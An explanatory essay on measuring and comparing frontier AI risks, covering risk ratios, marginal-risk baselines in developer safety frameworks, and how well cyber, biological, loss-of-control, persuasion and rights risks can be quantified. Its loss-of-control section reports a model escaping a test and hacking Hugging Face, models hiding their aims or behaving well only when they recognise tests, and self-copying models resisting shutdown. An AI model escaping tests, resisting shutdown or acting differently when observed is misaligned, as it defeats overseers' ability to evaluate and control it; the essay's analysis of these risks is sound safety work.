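Many decisions about AI are choices between two plans, such as releasing a model with or without an extra filter. The developer then needs to know which plan is safer, and may be able to work this out even if its estimates of both risks are badly wrong. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure the absolute risk (the total amount) with confidence, but that people can still make meaningful comparisons.

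### When the uncertain factor cancels

Let n be the number of attempted attacks a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. If h is the same under plans A and B, the ratio of the two risks is

(n_A × p_A × h) / (n_B × p_B × h) = (n_A × p_A) / (n_B × p_B)

The harm cancels, so it makes no difference to the ratio if h is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI coaches people in laboratory work and helps them plan attacks. In that future, an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza. The brackets give 90 per cent ranges.

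| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The two ranges for the annual chance overlap, but both include uncertainty that the two futures share, so the overlap does not show that AI coaching could leave the risk unchanged. If only 10 per cent of attacks become epidemics, for example, that is true with or without AI. The central estimate is a sevenfold increase, whether an epidemic kills 100,000 people or 10 million. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work gave lower median probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, but a similar ratio. The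 ratio is still uncertain, because Righetti had to judge how many more people could make a virus and how many of them would try.

The absolute increase in risk, unlike the ratio, depends on how many people an epidemic kills. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, AI coaching adds about 900 expected deaths a year, and at 10 million it adds 90,000. A government that values a life at $10 million would put the extra harm at $9 billion a year in the first case and $900 billion in the second, so it could be sure that a safeguard reduces the risk without knowing whether the safeguard is worth $20 billion a year.

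In practice, the uncertain factor may be similar under both plans without being identical. Suppose that each risk estimate is probably within a factor of 100 of the truth, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the ratio is equally likely to be within a factor of

100^√(2(1 − ρ))

| Correlation between the errors | The ratio is within a factor of |
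|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0 | 670 |

If the errors in two plans' risk estimates have a correlation of 0.9, an assessor could still be wrong about which plan is safer unless one looks at least eight times as risky as the other. When the correlation is below 0.5, the comparison is less certain than either estimate alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An uncertain factor doesn't cancel out of a comparison if the choice changes that factor. Righetti also considers AI that helps attackers find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, and including this raises the estimate from 14,000 expected deaths a year to 50,000. Suppose a developer can build only one of two filters. Attackers would cause one epidemic every 300 years with a newly discovered virus if the developer builds the first filter, or one every 100 years with a known virus if it builds the second.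 The first filter is better only if the new virus kills less than three times as many people as the known one, and nobody knows how deadly an undiscovered virus would be.

Comparisons between different kinds of risk can also be unreliable. Murray and colleagues say one benefit of numbers is that people can compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores are particularly likely to mislead in comparisons across domains. If an estimate for bioweapons could be wrong by a factor of 100 and one for cybercrime by a factor of 10, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

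Two estimates can differ by enough that errors of that size would not change which is larger. The lower end of Righetti's baseline is 146 expected deaths a year, or about $1.5 billion at $10 million per death. This is about 14 times the $102 million a year that SaferAI estimated for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms without AI. But the comparison covers only one route to an epidemic and one kind of cyberattack, so it does not show that all biological risks are larger than all cyber risks. Jackson and colleagues report that governments struggle to use catastrophic scenarios to set priorities because few methods exist for comparing them systematically.

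A comparison can also be right about everything in the model and miss most of the risk. Suppose that the paths to harm that assessors left out carry ten times the risk of those they included. If the modelled risk is 1, the total is 11. A safeguard that halves the modelled part brings the total down to 10.5, a cut of

0.5 / 11 ≈ 4.5 per cent

If the same safeguard raises the unmodelled risk by 5 per cent, the whole benefit disappears. For example, a developer might install an AI monitor to catch misuse and create a new risk by giving it access to sensitive systems. Righetti's model covers only lone attackers who start epidemics, and the report says that other threats, such as anthrax and state weapons programmes, need separate analysis.

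### Experts compare the risk of an epidemic

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The study gives these medians for the experts.

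| Condition | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last row's scenario, AI companies protect their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and keep the models' weights (the files needed to run them) private. The law also requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the experts' median estimates, these measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk AI had added.

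The fivefold increase in the second row is close to Righetti's sevenfold increase and the reviewers' sixfold increase, although the studies define the epidemic and the AI's abilities differently. This similarity mildly supports the idea that people agree more about ratios than about levels. But the studies are not fully independent, because the institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey.

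Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the experts' comparison should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But in a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Although the participants were different, this result casts doubt on the fivefold increase.

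*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how that later survey also tested a comparison against real results. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025.

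| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. However, only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so a rough 95 per cent interval for the true ratio of success rates is wide, from 0.2 to 2.8. It includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasts imply. The trial therefore clearly contradicts the forecast of 27 per cent but does not rule out the forecast ratio. It is also weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

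The ratio for one step can also differ from the ratio for the whole risk. Participants imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold increase in the novices' success rate only about doubled the estimated risk.

### Uplift and the moving baseline

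Uplift is a comparison too, and assessors choose different baselines for it. SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers use little or no AI. Other assessors compare a new model with the best models of 2023, with the developer's previous model, or with models competitors have already released. Developers often call the result marginal risk.

A baseline that includes competitors' models rises each time one of them releases something more dangerous. Start with an annual risk of 0.3 per cent, and suppose that every new model adds a tenth to the risk that earlier models created. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 10 per cent. After 24 releases, the annual risk is

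0.3 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 3 per cent

or ten times the original level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, in which each model looks safe as an addition while the total becomes unacceptable. A developer can also get under a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, as the blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* points out. One release that raised the risk by 50 per cent would break a 10 per cent limit, but five releases that each raised it by 8.5 per cent would not.

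In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied references to competitors' models in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks. One of the six was Anthropic's, which has since been rewritten. The table gives the wording that Williams and colleagues found in the other five and the July 2026 wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Developer | Clause |
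|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | May adjust its safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones and this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model is critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" |
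| Microsoft (February 2025) | Considers uplift over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | May justify going ahead partly by "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" |

OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still described as the foundation of its approach. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. But those safeguards would then have to be only slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor.

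Under Meta's wording, if two developers release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without its own model, so neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold them all liable.

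The argument for such clauses is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another without them. Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The argument does not apply to accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because a second unsafe model reaches more people. It does not apply to loss of control either. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. Developers also rarely know enough about a competitor's safeguards to judge whether they are weaker.

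Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now makes recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would break, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

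Anthropic has added some protection against a moving baseline. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its threshold compares a model's help with what attackers could do using only the best AI of 2023, so competitors' later releases don't change the baseline.

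Developers could report uplift against both a fixed baseline and competitors' current models, to show the total increase and the latest step. Most would need to do more testing first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

### Safer and safe enough

European transport regulators also use a moving baseline. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The baseline can therefore only become stricter, and passengers already accept the risk of the existing systems. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with AI. Often nobody can measure how well the old process works, but people have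 long treated it as safe. If it is safe, the organisation only needs to show that the AI adds no risk, and does not need an absolute estimate.

Frontier developers cannot use their competitors' models as such a baseline, because nobody has shown that the risk from those models is acceptable. The experts in the epidemic study thought that safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. A developer deciding whether to adopt the safeguards needs only that comparison, but a government deciding whether to allow the model needs to know whether 0.4 per cent is roughly right. At that rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 4 per cent. If the experts' figures are ten times too high, the ten-year chance is about 0.4 per cent, and if they are ten times too low, it is about 33 per cent. The safeguards reduce the annual risk by about two-thirds in all three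 cases, but a government might allow the model in one case and ban it in another.

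## Which frontier AI risks can be quantified

Whether anyone can find out if 0.4 per cent is roughly right depends on the kind of risk. Nobody alive has seen a supervolcano erupt, but geologists can still estimate how often it happens. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, and researchers at RAND ended up comparing volcanoes with AI. The table gives some of the findings of Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Princeton computer scientist.)

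| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in 10 million years | Craters and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in 15,000 years | A geological record with gaps |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates run from negligible to over 80% | Good on the direct effects of the weapons |
| Engineered pandemic | No figure | Little |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

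Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard, such as how it could happen, what it would do and how good the evidence is, rather than organizing their report around probabilities. They would have little confidence in any probability for the newest and least understood hazards, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also thought ranking such different hazards by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

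### What makes a risk measurable

Comparing volcanoes with AI suggests five conditions that make a risk easier to quantify. The most useful is a record of past events. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, 47 of them are enough to estimate that rate to within about a third. With only one event, the top of the 95 per cent range for the rate is 220 times the bottom, and with none, the record gives only an upper limit.

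Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, mostly from the past 50 million years. At the estimated rate of one every 15,000 years, there should have been more than 3,000 in that time. Erosion and burial often destroy the evidence, so the record probably misses most of them, though the true rate may also be lower than estimated. A count is of little use without knowing roughly what share of events it includes.

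Analysts also need to be able to describe how the harm would happen. In a supereruption, pressure builds underground until the rock above gives way, and sulphur gases then reach the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. It is much harder to predict how well people would cope. One eruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.7 per cent per century, while Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 10,000 per century. His estimate therefore implies that humanity would avoid existential catastrophe in about 98.5 per cent of such eruptions, which geologists cannot check.

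*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps step-by-step paths for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. A real catastrophe might follow a different path.

The outcome also has to be measurable, preferably in one unit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, put a million deaths in the same "catastrophic" category as a $100 billion loss, although at $10 million per life the deaths would be worth a hundred times as much. The survey also included harms with no unit, such as "global democratic collapse". The experts' average probability of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities by 2030 was 21.5 per cent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described this as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or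 of mass harm "that could kill millions", but a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have counted.

People can learn about large harms from small ones if both come about in the same way. A supereruption is at least 100 times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, but Willis and colleagues found no evidence that it works differently. Volcanologists can therefore extrapolate from ordinary eruptions to supereruptions, with some caution.

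Finally, the system has to stay the same for long enough to study, and no frontier AI risk fully meets this condition. A volcano will be much the same in ten years, but developers replace AI models within months, and the safeguards and users change too.

### The Oxford rule

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Under its recommendations, assessors should define the tiers with numbers if they can estimate likelihood and severity, with scenarios if the error bars are unacceptably large, and with the model's capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

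In a scenario-based system, the top tier is a representative disaster that has fully occurred, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. For loss of control, the top tier might be a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists every attempt to shut it down. A model that copies itself but shuts down when told to would be in a lower tier. Assessors can place an incident on this scale without knowing how likely the next step is.

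Most developers' frameworks rely on capability thresholds for almost everything, although the memo treats these as a last resort. Caputo and colleagues accept that capability tests are simpler, but warn that they show only the minimum a model can do.

The memo does not specify how large an error is unacceptable, but its recommendation of safety buffers suggests an answer. Suppose that the highest tolerable risk is L and that an estimate could be too low by a factor of k. To be safe, the estimate has to be below

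L / k

If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 and an estimate could be too low by a factor of 10, the estimate must be below 1 in 10,000. If it could be too low by a factor of 1,000, it must be below 1 in a million. If no frontier model could meet that threshold, every estimate would lead to the same decision, so there is little point in making one. Whether an error bar is too wide therefore depends on the decision as well as the evidence.

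The memo puts numerical estimates first, which is unsurprising because several SaferAI staff helped write it. Willis and colleagues first describe how each disaster would unfold, then estimate its likelihood where they can. The two approaches would often produce similar reports, because a good numerical estimate also needs a scenario.

### Cyberattacks

Cybercrime meets more of the conditions for quantification than any other catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Caputo and colleagues point out that security specialists have mature methods and a pre-AI baseline, and that victims already report many attacks. They also expect AI to break into weakly protected systems before well-protected ones, which would give some warning. The best-known method for estimating cyber losses, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, combines how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much each successful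 attack costs. SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted attacks follow a similar pattern.

The main obstacle is that incident records seldom show what AI contributed. An investigator may find malware on a company's network but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose criminals use AI in 300 of 1,000 attacks and investigators notice this in a fifth of those cases, so they record 60 AI-assisted attacks. If they notice it in two-fifths of cases the next year, the count doubles to 120 even though criminals still used AI in only 300 attacks. Even a perfect count would not show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

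Public databases do not supply the missing data. Ziosi and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and a similar OECD database rely on voluntary reports and are not interoperable. Jackson and colleagues add that existing methods for assessing cyber risk were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and cannot be used to assess AI systems that attack on their own.

The expected early warning could also fail if a developer releases a model so much better than the last that weak and strong systems become vulnerable in the same month. Numbers are therefore most useful for ordinary cybercrime, such as ransomware. There are too few past events to quantify the risk of an attack that cuts off a whole country's electricity for weeks, so assessors would do better to begin with a scenario.

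### Biological and chemical weapons

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons. A Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Neither attack involved AI or started an epidemic. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered viruses.

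Chemical attacks are somewhat easier to estimate. A nerve agent doesn't reproduce, so the harm depends largely on how much of it the attackers make and how well they spread it, and small attacks say something about larger ones. For a virus, what matters most is how many people each patient infects. If the average is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 people

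on average and then dies out. If the average is 1.1, the simplest epidemic model predicts that an outbreak which takes hold will infect about 18 per cent of the population unless people change their behaviour or get vaccinated. A slightly different virus could therefore turn a local incident into a global disaster, and experience with the first kind would be a poor guide to the second.

Caputo and colleagues suggest that work on one kind of weapon can help with another, since a group that wants to kill many people might use either. They also think governments are better placed than AI companies to find out what such groups can do.

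The best recent evidence comes from expert surveys and laboratory trials, including the study of how AI changes the risk of an epidemic. Evidence of this kind can be used to compare safeguards and to estimate the total risk within a wide range. The top of Righetti's range for the annual chance of an engineered epidemic without AI is 70 times the bottom. A numerical limit with a buffer large enough to cover that range would be hard to enforce.

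### Loss of control

People have never permanently lost control of an AI system, so there are no past cases to count. Caputo and colleagues add that the severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Even SaferAI told Fabien Roger that its approach to loss of control is very different from its cyber models and "more qualitative in nature".

Smaller incidents have begun to happen, such as the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Researchers could record such escapes the way volcanologists record small eruptions. But an escape by a model that pursued its assigned task too single-mindedly may be weak evidence of how likely a model is to hide its aims for months. Researchers would have to show that the two behaviors come about in the same way before using one to estimate the risk of the other.

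A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is not a problem for anyone who studies volcanoes. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the model recognises a share r of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the others are informative. The upper 95 per cent limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour is then about

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

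| Share of 10,000 tests that the model recognises | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| All | No limit |

Testers rarely know r, and a more capable model may recognise more of the tests, so the evidence could get weaker as the danger grows. A scenario-based assessment has the same problem, but it can include a separate step that sets out the evidence on whether the model is hiding something. A numerical estimate would have to include a guess about r and could depend mostly on that guess.

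### Automated AI research

A company can measure, at least roughly, how much AI speeds up its own research. Even this is difficult, because nobody can rerun the same year without AI to see how far the researchers would have got. The best recent evidence of the difficulty is the disagreement between Anthropic and METR over whether Anthropic had already doubled the pace of progress.

Even a precise measure of how much AI speeds up AI research would not be a risk estimate, because faster research might produce better safeguards or might produce dangerous models before anyone is ready for them. Any harm would come from another risk, such as a cyberattack or loss of control. Capability thresholds make sense here because the speed-up is a reason for caution even if nobody can estimate how much harm it will cause.

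Faster AI progress also makes the other risks harder to quantify. If the pace doubles, two years of incident records cover as much change as four years did before, so the older half is less relevant to current models.

### Mass persuasion

Damage to the information environment is partly quantifiable, although Caputo and colleagues consider it inherently qualitative. Researchers can measure persuasion in a randomised experiment by comparing people who talk to a chatbot with people who don't. It is harder to estimate how much harm the changed opinions cause.

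Suppose 30 per cent of voters use a chatbot, and it persuades 2 per cent of them to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. These switchers make up 0.6 per cent of all voters and narrow the lead by 1.2 percentage points. This would change who wins a very close election, but not most others. If the chatbot's arguments were honest and accurate, many people would not consider the result a harm.

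The 272 experts in the study ranked false information among the five most severe AI risks. Their judgements are some of the best recent evidence on the overall danger, but the study describes its percentages as summaries of belief, not verified frequencies. A developer could use experiments to track how persuasive its models are, and scenarios to judge how that persuasiveness might affect a democracy.

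### Damage to rights

AI systems have violated people's fundamental rights many times. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's rights agency, FRA, adds interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. Many of these systems are much simpler than frontier models, but companies and governments can use frontier models for the same tasks.

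Ziosi and colleagues cite Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, for the view that harms such as discrimination are hard to capture in clear estimates, even with qualitative categories. Yeung has also questioned whether organisations can manage risks to rights alongside risks to health and safety. She co-wrote the collection of cases, which defines harm as an interference with a fundamental right. By that definition, a wrongful arrest is a harm even if the police release the person within an hour and the arrest costs them nothing.

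Some rights harms should not be reduced to numbers, because the numbers would leave out what makes those harms wrong. For example, a city might use an AI system to detect welfare fraud that saves €5 million a year and wrongly accuses 400 people. If an assessor values each false accusation at €500, the total harm is €200,000, far less than the savings. A higher value might reverse the result, but the deeper objection is that a government may not violate people's rights just because doing so saves money.

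An assessment can count violations of rights without putting a price on them. If a city's AI system wrongly accuses 6 per cent of families from one ethnic group and 2 per cent of everyone else, those figures are strong evidence of discrimination. Someone who opposes pricing rights should still want the city to publish the figures.

Most rights also have limits, so judges and regulators have to weigh them against other aims. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman observe that the EU's proposed AI Act applied the language of risk to rights violations that are "difficult to quantify". *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* proposes weighing the protection of rights against companies' legitimate purposes and the cost of regulation. A court can do this by giving reasons, without assigning a monetary value to each consideration.

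More data could help a great deal in quantifying the risks from biological weapons or loss of control, but it will not settle Yeung's objection. The table below gives the results for all six risks. The ratings are judgements, and some could change quickly as evidence accumulates.

| Risk | Past events | Path to harm | Measurable outcome | Do small harms come first? | Stable system | Most suitable method |
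|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Many | Mostly known | Yes | Usually | Partly | Numbers for common attacks, scenarios for the worst |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Few | Partly known | Yes | More for chemical than biological | Partly | Wide bands and comparisons |
| Loss of control | No catastrophe, a few smaller incidents | Partly known | Partly | Unclear | No | Scenarios |
| Automated AI research | No catastrophe | Indirect | Speed, but not harm | Unclear | No | Capability thresholds |
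| Mass persuasion | Some | Partly known | Opinions, but not the damage to society | Unclear | No | Experiments and scenarios |
| Damage to rights | Many | Often known | Cases, but not their full seriousness | Yes | Often | Legal judgement, supported by counts |

### Do risks without numbers get less attention?

Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when they are inaccurate or irrelevant. They also note that published AI risk scenarios tend to focus on a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats. Researchers may choose these areas because the dangers are serious, but they may also choose them because they know how to study them. Willis and colleagues compare the mistake of choosing risks for that second reason to searching under a lamppost because the light is better there.

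Their own report shows how easily uncertainty can limit planning. It lists ways to respond to and recover from every other hazard, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war, but marks this step "not applicable" for AI because the possible paths and outcomes are too uncertain. Yet a government could prepare for some AI disasters, such as a long power cut after a cyberattack, without knowing how likely they are.

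A good estimate does not guarantee attention either. Supereruptions are more than 600 times as frequent as strikes by 3-kilometre asteroids, according to Willis and colleagues' figures. NASA has an office for defending the planet against asteroids, but there is no organised international effort to monitor supervolcanoes. Part of the reason is that people might be able to deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody knows how to stop an eruption. (Smaller asteroids, which hit more often, also justify some of the effort.)

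People can also worry about risks they find hard to measure. The 272 experts ranked concentration of power and false information among the five most severe AI risks. However, the survey asked them for probabilities, so it does not show how they would treat a risk without one. The researchers also warn that experts may have focused on easily quantified harms, such as financial losses. Loss of control has no reliable estimate but still gets much public attention, as the reaction to Evan Hubinger's post showed.

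The danger of neglect is probably greatest in budgets. Suppose that a developer can afford either a filter that prevents $20 million of expected cybercrime a year or a monitoring system that might prevent a loss of control. If the developer leaves the second benefit blank, the filter wins by default. The developer could instead ask how large the benefit would have to be. If monitoring costs $10 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, it pays for itself by reducing the annual probability by

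$10 million / $10 trillion = one in a million

To match the filter's $20 million benefit at the same cost, the monitoring system would have to reduce the risk by two in a million. Many people could judge whether that is plausible without estimating the total risk. If it is, that is a reason to keep considering the system and look more closely at whether it works. It should not settle the decision, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any expense, as in Pascal's wager.

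Tiers can also cover risks that have no numerical estimate. Under the Oxford rule, a scenario can trigger the same safeguards as a number, so a developer doesn't need to express loss of control in dollars before acting on it. Assessors would still struggle to compare a tier based on a scenario with one based on expected deaths. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. If regulators decided that it should, a developer could not offset an unacceptable loss-of-control risk with a low estimate for cybercrime, and assessors would not have to add the two risks together.
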